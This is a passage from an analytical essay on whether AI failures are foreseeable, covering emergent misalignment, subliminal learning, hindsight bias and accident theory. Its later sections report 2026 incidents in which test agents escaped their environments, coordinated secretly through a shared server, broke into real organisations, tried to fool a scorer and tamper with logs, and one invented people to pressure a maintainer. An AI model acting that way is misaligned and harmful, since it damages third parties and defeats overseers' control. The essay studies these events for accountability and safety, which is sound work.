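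In November 2026, Domingues and colleagues still described the cause as contested. They point out that each explanation is based on a different mix of models, data and training methods, so nobody has tested the explanations against one another. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and separately measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. Models with almost the same overall rate of misbehaviour could misbehave in quite different ways.

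Developers can now foresee that fine-tuning a model on harmful answers may cause broad misbehaviour. It is harder to predict what form the misbehaviour will take, or to rule it out when the training data looks innocent. One dataset of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, also causes broad misbehaviour.

### Subliminal learning

Developers often train one model on text that another has written, and they filter the text first to remove anything unwanted. The model being trained can still pick up a preference that the filtered text doesn't express. Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025 and called the effect subliminal learning.

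In an experiment described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), researchers instruct one copy of a model, the teacher, to love cats, and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers, fine-tune a second copy, the student, on the remaining lists, and ask the student for its favourite animal. Someone who read every line of the training data would see only numbers. Yet in a later version of the experiment, reported in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026), the students named a cat in 42% of their answers, compared with 8% for the original model.

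Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical account for a teacher and student that begin with the same parameters. The idea can be put roughly as follows. Suppose that training has moved the teacher from the shared starting point θ to θ + d, where d is small. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jd, where J is a table of how much each output changes when each parameter changes. Training the student to close that gap moves its parameters by a small positive multiple of JᵀJd. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is:

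dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|²

A square can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, whatever the input is about. The argument fails for models that start with unrelated parameters, because the difference between them is not small. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the preference did not pass between such models. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) likewise concluded that a shared starting point is required.

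Nief and colleagues gave developers another reason to worry less, arguing that the effect comes from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended heavily on the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. One student named the wolf in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50% when the instruction was the same in training and testing, but in only 13% when the researchers left it out of the test.

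By October 2026, neither reassurance could be relied on. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small models and found that preferences could pass from a teacher model to a student model with different starting parameters, training data, size or architecture. Preferences also passed when the researchers trained all of a model's parameters. The effect was much weaker between unlike models. When teacher and student began as the same Pythia model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more strongly than any student in the control group did, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. Between two different architectures, only 14% of students did so, with a median gain of 2.5 points.

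Tang and colleagues also tested whether the signal lay in how often the teacher produced each number. They replaced every number in the training lists with a random one, preserving only those frequencies. Between 40% and 92% of the effect survived in the Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% survived in a second family, OLMo, so the frequencies explain only part of the effect. All of these models were far smaller than frontier models, where effect sizes may differ.

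A developer who read the research in 2025 might have chosen a teacher model from an unrelated family as a precaution. Theory and experiment both supported that choice, but it would have weakened the effect without reliably preventing it. The belief that the precaution would work lasted little more than a year. Nobody was harmed, so this was not an epistemic accident, but a belief like this could cause one.

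The effect also spreads to parts of a system that nobody meant to change. Amjith and colleagues took students trained only on numbers and used them to interpret requests in an image generator, which then drew cats more often. The subject passes from one model to another more reliably than the attitude does. Teachers instructed to hate cats also produced students that drew more cats, and in text these students named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers.

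### Hard questions and easy ones

Frontier models can surprise people even when nobody has fine-tuned them. A model that copes with a hard case may fail an easier one. Engineers normally assume the opposite about a system, as a bridge that carries a lorry will carry a car. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people would find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them.

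The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues had grouped the questions into families of four close variants. When they required a model to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, these five models' average score fell to 85.8%. Part of this drop is to be expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time if its errors are independent. But a developer who ran each question once would have seen only the higher figure and might have concluded that the models were reliable.

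Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, and they chose ones where a failure would look absurd. The exam therefore does not measure how often models fail at everyday tasks. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Each of these failures may surprise the person who encounters it, but anyone who has read the results can expect failures of that kind, so a firm that lets a model read gauges unchecked could not plausibly call a misreading unforeseeable.

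Some models can also recognise when they are being tested and may then behave differently, so their test results may not predict how they will behave in real use. An aluminium panel, by contrast, responds to pressure the same way in a laboratory as in the air. Testers can make their prompts more realistic, but they first have to know which features mark a prompt as a test.

### Can developers make surprises rarer?

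Besides counting failures and applying the 3/n rule, developers can use the method described in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) to estimate the frequency of behaviour that never appeared in a test. The method works because a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so testers can often calculate how likely a harmful answer was even when the model gave a safe one.

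Suppose a tester tries 10,000 prompts and sees no harmful answers. The model's probabilities show that 100 of the prompts had more than a one in a million chance of producing a harmful answer. Ten had more than a one in 100,000 chance, and one had more than a one in 10,000 chance. Each time the chance rises tenfold, prompts that reach it become ten times rarer. If that pattern continues, about one prompt in ten million has more than a one in ten chance of producing a harmful answer. A service that receives a billion prompts a day would get about 100 of these daily.

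The researchers fitted a more sophisticated curve to the most dangerous prompts in their test sets, and it forecast well how common such prompts would be in a larger set. A log-normal curve, a common choice for skewed data, moderately underestimated the extremes and so hugely underestimated how often the behaviour would occur. Like the 3/n rule, the forecast also assumes that future prompts will resemble the test prompts. The tester also has to decide in advance what to look for, which in these experiments was often a particular keyword. People who fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code in 2024 had no reason to forecast how often it would praise Hitler.

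Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, might catch problems nobody thought to ask about. Wang and colleagues found that activity in the toxic persona feature distinguished the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones. Sometimes this activity revealed misalignment before their tests of the models' answers did. But they identified the feature by studying models they already knew to be misaligned, and an alarm based on it could miss a failure that works differently.

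Some evidence suggests that examining a model's internals may not reliably identify what causes misalignment. Li and colleagues trained one version of a model on bad medical advice and another on insecure code, then looked for the internal direction associated with misalignment in each. The two directions had almost nothing in common, and removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made its misbehaviour worse. Vetter and colleagues found that only a fifth of the features they had flagged as suspicious caused misalignment when strengthened.

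Amjith and colleagues built a tool to detect subliminal learning. It examines how fine-tuning changed a model's parameters and finds the words that the change makes more likely. It identified the hidden trait in nearly every student model without access to the training data. However, the tool needs the original model for comparison, and the trait has to correspond to a word, such as "cat". It might therefore miss a tendency to mislead users only in certain circumstances.

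Automated auditing uses one AI model to question another or grade its answers, which lets developers check far more behaviour than people could review. Domingues and colleagues used two AI judges to grade answers to 3,202 test items. This works only if the judges grade accurately. When Li and colleagues scored 200 answers by hand, the correlation between their scores and an AI judge's was about 0.6. That may be good enough to compare averages, but it gives little assurance that the judge would spot a single dangerous answer among a million. An audit also covers only the kinds of misbehaviour its designers thought to include, and Domingues and colleagues say their list of eight is incomplete.

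Repairing a model can be much easier than predicting its faults. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment that training on insecure code had caused. A developer that notices an early failure may therefore be able to prevent the next one with little extra training.

### Are most AI failures ordinary lapses?

A sceptic could accept all these experiments and still say that most AI failures are familiar engineering lapses, such as skipping a test, giving a program more access than it needs, or releasing its output without checking it. The surprises, by contrast, came from laboratories where researchers deliberately trained models on flawed code or told them to adore cats. More realistic training sometimes has a weaker effect. Wang and colleagues studied models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks and found more deception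 and more sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. Human-written data caused broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent.

The sceptic is probably right about most failures, and Downer accepts something similar about accidents in general. But a lapse and a false belief can contribute to the same accident. At Aloha, the airline's inspectors missed cracks they should have found, and Boeing's engineers misjudged what such cracks could do. Similarly, a company that fine-tunes a model and releases it without retesting it is careless, but the test it skipped might not have revealed the danger. The insecure-code model refused to give a napalm recipe. Betley's team exposed the problem by asking it casual questions about boredom and wishes. Few people would have thought to ask a programming assistant such questions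 before then, but anyone who fine-tunes a model now has good reason to.

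## How can an investigator tell an unforeseeable failure from a negligent one?

An investigator has to reconstruct what people knew before an accident and what they could easily have found out. This is hard because anyone who knows how events turned out struggles to imagine not knowing. Betley's team could show that emergent misalignment surprised experts because it had surveyed them before publishing. Most investigators have no such survey and must rely on documents and memories, which people interpret differently once they know about the accident.

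### How knowing the outcome changes judgement

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, describes the classic experiments on hindsight bias. Fischhoff gave students in Israel short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war that began in 1814 between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Each description came with four possible outcomes. He told some students nothing about what had happened and told each of the other groups that a different one of the four outcomes had occurred. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been.

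Students who had not been told who won gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who believed the British had won gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the estimate rose from 21% to 38% among students who believed it had happened. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, and in every one, people who believed the reported outcome had happened rated it as more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

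The students also weighed the evidence differently depending on who they believed had won. One sentence said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In one group, students who believed the British had won rated its relevance at 5.8 out of 7, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. Similarly, an old memo about corrosion can seem like a much clearer warning to an investigator who knows that a roof later came off.

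Asking people to ignore the outcome hardly helped. The average gap was still 9.2 points when Fischhoff told students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and 8.7 points when he asked them to guess the answers of other students who had not known it.

Researchers disagree about how strong hindsight bias is. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found a modest average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of repeated experiments, lists one successful replication of the 1975 results, with 890 participants, and two failed ones. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), tested 431 Brazilians and found an effect of only 0.12 across all its comparisons.

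In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) studied judgements of blame like those an investigator makes. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording about a drawbridge in Duluth. The city could pay an operator $100,000 a year to watch the bridge in winter and raise it if ice or a loose boat blocked the river. A flood would cost $1 million, so hiring the operator was worthwhile only if the chance of a preventable flood in any year was above 10%. Some students played members of a planning committee deciding whether to hire the operator. The rest played jurors after the city had decided against it and a flood had damaged a bakery. Both groups heard essentially the same testimony, including that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years but had never reached the height of the new bridge.

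Only 24% of the planners chose to hire an operator, but 57.7% of the jurors held the city liable for not hiring one. The judge warned a separate group of jurors about hindsight and asked them to think of other ways events could have turned out, but 56.0% of them still held the city liable.

The experiment was small, with about 25 students in each group, and the students decided alone, whereas real jurors would have discussed the case with one another. It also cannot show which group was right. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that the planners may have erred, since people may underestimate the chance of something that has not yet happened. But most people could condemn a firm's precautions afterwards even if most would have been satisfied with them beforehand.

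Ignoring the outcome completely would also be a mistake. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, criticises courts for failing to consider systematically what an outcome can reveal about how likely it was. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that a part fails once in 1,000 uses, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it fails once in ten. If the part fails on its first use, the probability that it is the bad kind rises to:

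(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 92%

The failure is strong evidence that the risk was high. Investigators go wrong when they also treat it as evidence that the engineer knew, or could have known, that the risk was high.

### Are Downer's own examples epistemic accidents?

Critics of Downer's idea can start with the Aloha accident, because the NTSB blamed the airline's maintenance and the FAA's case history lists 18 years of warnings. Reports of corrosion in the 737's joints began in 1970. In 1972 Boeing switched to a thicker joint whose rivets could carry the load without glue, but aircraft already in service kept the old one. Reports that tear straps were coming unstuck began in 1974. In 1981 a Far Eastern Air Transport 737 broke up over Taiwan, probably because of extensive corrosion in its lower fuselage.

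By 1987 cracks had appeared at several joints, and Boeing advised airlines on inspecting all of them. The FAA made inspection compulsory only for the two joints it thought most likely to crack. The Aloha aircraft failed at one of the others. Investigators also found cracks at a joint the order did cover, which the required electrical inspection should have detected. They could not establish whether anyone had carried out that inspection. Staff had come to regard bulging skin and popped rivets across the airline's 737s as normal. A passenger boarding Flight 243 noticed a crack in the fuselage but did not tell the crew.

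Downer replies in a footnote that Aloha said it had complied with all the FAA's requirements, and that the airline faced few sanctions, if any. The missing inspection records make Aloha's claim hard to accept. His better defence is the FAA's own admission that people in the industry knew about the corrosion and cracking but did not fully understand what they implied. They still trusted the tear straps. Aloha is therefore a good example of a well-supported false belief, but not of a blameless accident.

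Downer's case for Fukushima has a similar weakness. In *Fukushima*, Nöggerath, Geller and Gusiakov (2011) partly agree with him, calling the 1960s flood defences "arguably, marginally acceptable" by the science of the time. But they say the plant's operator and the regulators ignored what scientists learned from the 1970s onwards about the likelihood of a large earthquake and tsunami. At least one member of a government advisory committee gave a clear warning.

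In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) call it a misconception that disasters such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and Fukushima were freak accidents, because people knew of the hazards but failed to act on them for social, political and economic reasons. They think AI developers are repeating this pattern by treating their technology as too new for the lessons of older industries to apply.

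Their examples are persuasive, but famous disasters are a biased sample. After a catastrophe, investigators search the files for warnings and usually find some. Nobody searches as hard through the files of plants that never failed, which may contain as many warnings. A warning is stronger evidence of negligence if it was specific and the people who received it could have distinguished it from the many that were not followed by a disaster.

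Downer anticipated the worry that firms will use the idea of epistemic accidents as an excuse. He says that these are only a subset of accidents, and that recognising them does not rule out culpable errors. He also points out that nobody punishes scientists when a theory about cancer is overturned. However, he admits that he has no simple rule for telling blameless accidents from the rest, so an investigator still has no way of deciding which accidents belong in the category.

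### When warnings become routine

Many cases are hard to judge because the people involved were sincere. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and described the normalisation of deviance, her term for how an organisation gradually accepts a departure from its own safety rules because nothing terrible has happened yet. Hot gas had been eroding the rubber O-rings that sealed the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers recorded the damage openly, and each safe return made it look more acceptable.

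The reasoning was also statistically weak. *Challenger*'s last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th, and by the 3/n rule, 24 flights without a disaster rule out only failure rates above about 12%.

Downer suggests instead that because complex machines always depart from predictions in countless small ways, engineers could not have known beforehand which departure mattered. This is plausible for the early shuttle flights, but less so for the night before the Challenger launch, when engineers at the company that made the boosters argued for a delay because they feared that the seals would fail in the cold.

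Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI developers are drifting in the same way. Competition puts pressure on anyone who wants to delay a release, and the burden of proof shifts to them. Developers treat good test scores and uneventful releases as evidence that the next, more capable model will be safe. A safety team's concerns may never reach the executives who decide, and several safety researchers have publicly resigned, complaining that products came before safety. Developers also write, administer and enforce most of the safety rules meant to restrain them.

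The argument rests largely on analogy and on what outsiders can see. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their historical cases, which were all disasters, cannot show how often such drift ends in disaster. But the idea still gives investigators a reason to look beyond whether a firm's engineers honestly believed a system was safe, as NASA's managers did. Investigators also have to find out whether that belief grew stronger because of new evidence or merely because time had passed.

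### Five questions for an investigator

These disputes suggest five questions that an investigator can answer largely from records:

1. Which assumption failed?
2. Who held it, and on what evidence?
3. Did contrary evidence exist, and could the firm have obtained it?
4. Would an affordable test have exposed the error?
5. How did the firm handle earlier anomalies?

In a hypothetical case, a company sells an AI assistant that answers gardeners' questions, including how much weedkiller to mix into a tank of water. Customers complain that its answers are too long, so the company fine-tunes it on several thousand short answers, none of them about chemicals. The company then tests the new version on 3,000 questions about doses, and every answer is correct. Two months after release, the assistant tells a man to mix his spray ten times too strong, and he becomes seriously ill. It turns out that the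 new version often gets doses wrong if the customer has mentioned a pet earlier in the conversation.

The investigator has to describe the failed assumption at the right level of detail. The useful description is the belief the company acted on, that training the assistant to be brief would leave its doses unchanged. The company will want to say that nobody could have guessed that a dog would affect a dose, but almost any accident is unforeseeable when described so narrowly. The injured man's lawyer will say that the company assumed its product was safe, a description so broad that it would make every accident foreseeable.

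The 3,000 correct answers are evidence for that belief. By the 3/n rule they put the error rate below 0.1%, but only for isolated questions like those in the test, whereas customers have conversations. The investigator should look for a document written before the release that states the belief and the reasons for it, since memories are unreliable. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to predict what would happen. Months later, for events they thought had occurred, people remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had.

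Contrary evidence was also easy to find. By 2026 anyone could read that narrow fine-tuning can change behaviour unrelated to the training examples. If the only evidence had been in a competitor's private files, this company might have been able to call the accident unforeseeable, though the competitor could hardly have said the same about a similar accident of its own.

When judging what an affordable test would have shown, the investigator must not rely on knowing what went wrong. Asking about weedkiller after mentioning a dog would have been an easily affordable test, but nobody had a reason to try it. The company did have a reason to replay old customer conversations through the new version and compare the doses. If one conversation in 100 produced a wrong dose, 1,000 replays would almost certainly have revealed the problem. If only one in 100,000 did, even 20,000 replays would have missed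 it about four times in five.

Finally, suppose that three customers had reported in the first month that a dose did not match the label, and that staff had sent refunds and recorded the complaints as typing errors. Even if the company could reasonably have trusted the system at release, it could not reasonably have done so after those complaints.

The company was negligent if the fault was common, it ran no replays and it ignored three complaints. If instead the fault was rare, 20,000 replays were clean and no one had complained, then the company had good reason for its belief about the retraining, and the accident was epistemic, at least with respect to that belief.

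Investigators can reduce hindsight bias by having outside engineers review the evidence without knowing the outcome. They could remove the accident from the file, mix the file with those of releases that went well, and ask the engineers which releases they would have approved. A court can rarely hide an accident from a jury, but an investigating body could do so with a technical panel. If the case is too well known for that, the reviewers should at least have to write down why events might have gone differently. Kamin and Rachlinski note that the studies that reduced the bias made people do this, whereas the judge in their own study only asked jurors to think about it.

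### Can a release be careless if nobody could foresee the failure?

Even the more careful version of the gardening company, which did not know about pets, knew that a wrong dose could hurt someone and that retrained models sometimes do things nobody expected. A developer can foresee a failure at three levels of detail, and each allows a different precaution.

| What the developer can foresee | In the gardening case | What it can do |
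|---|---|---|
| The mechanism | Mentioning a pet changes the dose. | Retrain the assistant to remove the fault. |
| The kind of harm | The assistant may give a dangerous dose for some reason. | Check every dose automatically against the product label. |
| The existence of surprises | The new version may do something nobody has thought of. | Release it to a few customers first, watch closely and keep the old version ready. |

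An automatic check against the label would have prevented the injury even if no one had known about pets. The company's belief about retraining may have been reasonable, but it was unreasonable to leave out a cheap check on a known danger. An inquiry should therefore usually not end with the mechanism of the failure, although that is what a firm will most want to argue about. How far the law requires a harm to be foreseeable is a separate matter.

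The hardest cases are those in which even the kind of harm is new, as malicious advice from a coding assistant was in early 2025. The developer could have foreseen only that something might go wrong. On one view, this is enough to make a release careless. After an accident, a firm can correctly say that no test reveals everything, but it knew that before the release too. Downer's theory predicts more epistemic accidents in more innovative systems, so the maker of a very innovative system has less excuse for being unprepared for one.

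A firm is not negligent merely because it released a product knowing that surprises happen. Every new drug, aircraft or bridge design might fail in some unknown way, and Downer remarks that refusing to fly until every fact is known would mean never flying. If this general awareness were enough, every release would be negligent, and the word would no longer separate careful firms from careless ones.

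An investigator therefore shouldn't call a release careless just because surprises were known to be likely, but that knowledge is a good reason to judge how the firm carried out the release. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter on the attack on Pearl Harbor: "Since no magic will provide certainty, our plans must work without it." A developer can limit the harm from a failure it cannot describe in advance, and the arithmetic of the Duluth drawbridge still applies.

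Suppose a company has ten million customers, and two of its last 20 updates had a serious fault that nobody expected. It might estimate a 10% chance that the next update has one too. If such a fault would injure one customer in 10,000 before the company noticed, releasing the update to everyone would injure 1,000 people if the fault exists, or 100 on average given the 10% chance. Releasing it to only 100,000 customers for the first month cuts the average to one, provided the company notices the injuries and stops. The other customers lose a month's use of the improvement. If that delay does less harm than the 99 injuries it avoids on average, releasing the update to everyone at once is careless, even though nobody can say what the fault will be.

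The calculation depends on an accurate count of past surprises, which hindsight bias makes harder to keep. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) warns that seeing no surprises in the past could lead to many in the future. A firm that decides after each of ten failures that it should have foreseen the problem may record ten lapses and no surprises, and then expect no surprises in the future. It would do better to have its engineers write down what they expect before each release.

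A limited release also catches only faults that show up in a small group. If a fault injures one customer in a million, a trial with 100,000 will probably miss it. Twenty updates without a catastrophe are weak evidence of safety, since the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 15% on the chance of a catastrophe per update. A developer that publishes a model's parameters needs stronger evidence before release, because it cannot recall downloaded copies the way a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. It also needs protections that do not depend on withdrawing the model.

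## Have any AI failures so far been unforeseeable?

Developers and testers have published enough about five failures since April 2025 to judge them by the five questions above. None was an epistemic accident from start to finish, because in each case somebody had seen a warning or could easily have found one. But the most serious began when AI agents that OpenAI had set to work separately found one another and cooperated, which surprised experts.

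### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was running the models as agents, which are copies of a model that use software tools to work through a long task by themselves. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure the models' full ability. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

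A technical report that OpenAI published in August gives the fullest record of what the company's staff knew. The trouble began during training on 12 May, when an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note on a shared internal server asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. By 26 May agents were also using the server to reach the internet, which OpenAI had not allowed. Around that time an internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access.

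On 27 June a security monitor raised an alarm. The staff who responded traced it to a run of ExploitGym, the hacking test, and found that agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' traffic knocked the server out. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July and discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of the server. Engineers took it offline, closed the route the agents had used and rebuilt it, which also happened to wipe the message board. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. By the end of the next day, agents had set up a new message board and were back on the internet.

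Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before anyone knew where it came from. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the break-in to an autonomous system of AI agents. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer checking whether its data was safe. On 19 July, OpenAI staff found the agents' activity after another alarm, and on 20 July they matched their evidence with Hugging Face's. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, ten weeks after the first note.

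### What was new about it

Cheating on tests was not new. Developers call it reward hacking when a model finds an unintended way to earn a high score. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a game-playing program from a decade ago that circled a boat-racing course collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some of those incidents may have happened after July, but the general pattern was familiar well before then.

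The agents' cooperation was new. OpenAI invited two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the agents' messages and written reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents divided up the work, and some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information.

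The investigators also corrected OpenAI's first account of the motive, which was that the models had gone to Hugging Face for the test's solutions (OpenAI, 2026). In fact, agents had worked out within hours how to generate the right answer to any task. They had read the paper describing the test and concluded that an automatic scorer would check their logs and reject answers obtained by cheating. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how to fool this scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

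Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that when she started, she had imagined a few agents escaping separately. She had not expected the scale, the secret messaging, the real motive, the willingness to make sacrifices for other agents or the attempts to tamper with logs. This is only one person's recollection, but she is an expert in this kind of risk, and hindsight bias would have tended to make her remember expecting more than she did.

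### Why the agents did it

Wijk and colleagues trace the behaviour largely to the design of the test. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the way the instructions require. An agent with an impossible task tends to look for a way to cheat. In this case, that search led agents to the shared server, where they came across one another. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once and given some of them enough computing time to run for days, so there were many potential participants and ample time to organise them.

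OpenAI's own figures support this. The 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that none of its models had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also identifies a cause in training. It had trained its models to cooperate through an approved tool, and after the incident it searched its training records and found rare cases in which agents without the tool had improvised their own channels, a habit that training then reinforced.

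The independent report explains the agents' conduct better than it explains OpenAI's. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July. They spent six days on site. Their agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well the safeguards worked and how OpenAI had handled the earlier alarms. OpenAI had asked them to consider whether the test contributed. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the logs, although about 5% of the agents involved were copies of that model. They say they cannot rule out that it misled them.

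### Could OpenAI have foreseen it?

OpenAI had relied on the assumptions that agents could not escape the test environment and that agents running separately would not work together.

The grounds for believing the agents were contained were always fairly weak. Every agent could reach the same server, which was connected to the internet. The agents got through by finding previously unknown flaws. OpenAI could not have predicted those particular flaws, but a security engineer can expect a shared server with an outside connection to be a weak point without knowing how an intruder will use it. A commenter on Cotra's essay asked why the tests had not run on machines with no connection at all. The agents did need to install software, but OpenAI could have supplied it in advance with some inconvenience.

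The belief about cooperation was much better founded at the start of May. No one had published a case of hundreds of isolated agents organising themselves, and even people who studied such risks did not expect one. If the attack had happened then, without any earlier sign, OpenAI could have made a good argument that this part of it was an epistemic accident.

That argument no longer held by 7 July. The internal team had seen the message board six weeks earlier, and so had the staff who handled the June alarm. Six weeks was long enough to learn from that first sighting, or at least to pause a test. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board or did not grasp what it meant. That may well be true, but it would still be a failure of foresight in Turner's sense.

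The on-call staff in June have a better excuse, and it is easy to judge them harshly in hindsight. They were looking at a test designed to make models attack computers, so signs of an attack would not have seemed strange. The decision to resume testing in July is harder to defend, because agents had just taken control of a company server. Like BOAC with its Comets, OpenAI fixed the causes it had identified and carried on without knowing the full explanation.

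A practical check was also available, because OpenAI already offered customers a system in which one model reviews another's risky actions. In preliminary experiments, its researchers later ran that system on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run they tried. Such a reviewer can watch without intervening, so it need not have distorted the measurement of the models' abilities.

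The July incident was therefore a failure of foresight, and the decision to resume testing may have been negligent. Whether it was depends partly on what the internal team reported in May, and to whom. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled the early signs, but concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of them could have triggered an earlier response. That wording is slightly generous to the company, because its staff had identified the message board before the attack.

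It is fair to say that nobody could have prepared for the scale and organisation of the attack, but that doesn't excuse letting agents back onto a shared server after they had already used one to reach the internet. OpenAI encouraged the rival view, that nobody could have prepared for an event of this kind, by calling the incident "unprecedented" in its first statement.

### Anthropic's open connection

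OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to start searching its own records on 23 July. By the next day it had found three incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that models taking part in hacking exercises had broken into the systems of three real organisations, in some cases as early as April. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had contacted successfully had noticed the break-in.

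The instructions told each model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But the test machines were online because Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, had misunderstood each other. Anthropic admits that careful checks of the connections before testing would have helped to reveal this, and anyone could have checked by trying to open a public web page from a test machine. The lapse was ordinary and probably negligent, since both firms knew that the exercises asked a model to attack whatever it could find.

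It is harder to say whether anyone could have foreseen how the models behaved once they were online. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that its target was a real company and kept going. Claude Mythos 5 wrote early on that its plan would be unacceptable if the internet were real, then concluded on poor grounds that it wasn't real. An unreleased research model stopped when it worked out that its target was real.

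In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models had written that they believed everything around them was simulated. It withdrew that judgement six weeks later. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through the incident with clearer signs that it was on the real internet. The model acknowledged more often that it might do real harm but attacked anyway, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the models were reckless and interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue.

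Anthropic had reported milder forms of both faults in documents accompanying earlier models, so this kind of failure was foreseeable. The severity surprised the company. Its pre-release tests had not revealed it because none combined a hacking exercise with mixed signals about whether the targets were real. One could fairly cite that gap to argue that the behaviour was unforeseeable. But the behaviour would have harmed nobody if the machines had been offline, as both firms assumed they were.

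Anthropic's change of mind also shows that early verdicts can be unreliable. The company offered its first explanation in good faith, after a search that lasted days, and based it largely on what the models had written about their own beliefs. Its first search missed some records. Anthropic scanned those in August and found a fourth incident, from January.

### The British test with the internet left on

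The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave its agents internet access because it wanted to know what a model could do with the resources a human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise by seven models in July 2026. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions in total against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

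AISI says it did not anticipate behaviour this severe. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, and AISI says deception of this kind had been largely theoretical until recently. Its October research gives some support to the claim that the danger was hard to see. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put the model into simulated copies of the exercise. It often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. A tester who had only asked Mythos 5 about such attacks might therefore have been wrongly reassured, as with the insecure-code model.

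Watching the model work would have been more informative. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. At that rate, ten closely supervised trial runs would have had about a 90% chance of revealing the problem. This estimate is rough because the runs were not independent. Some agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

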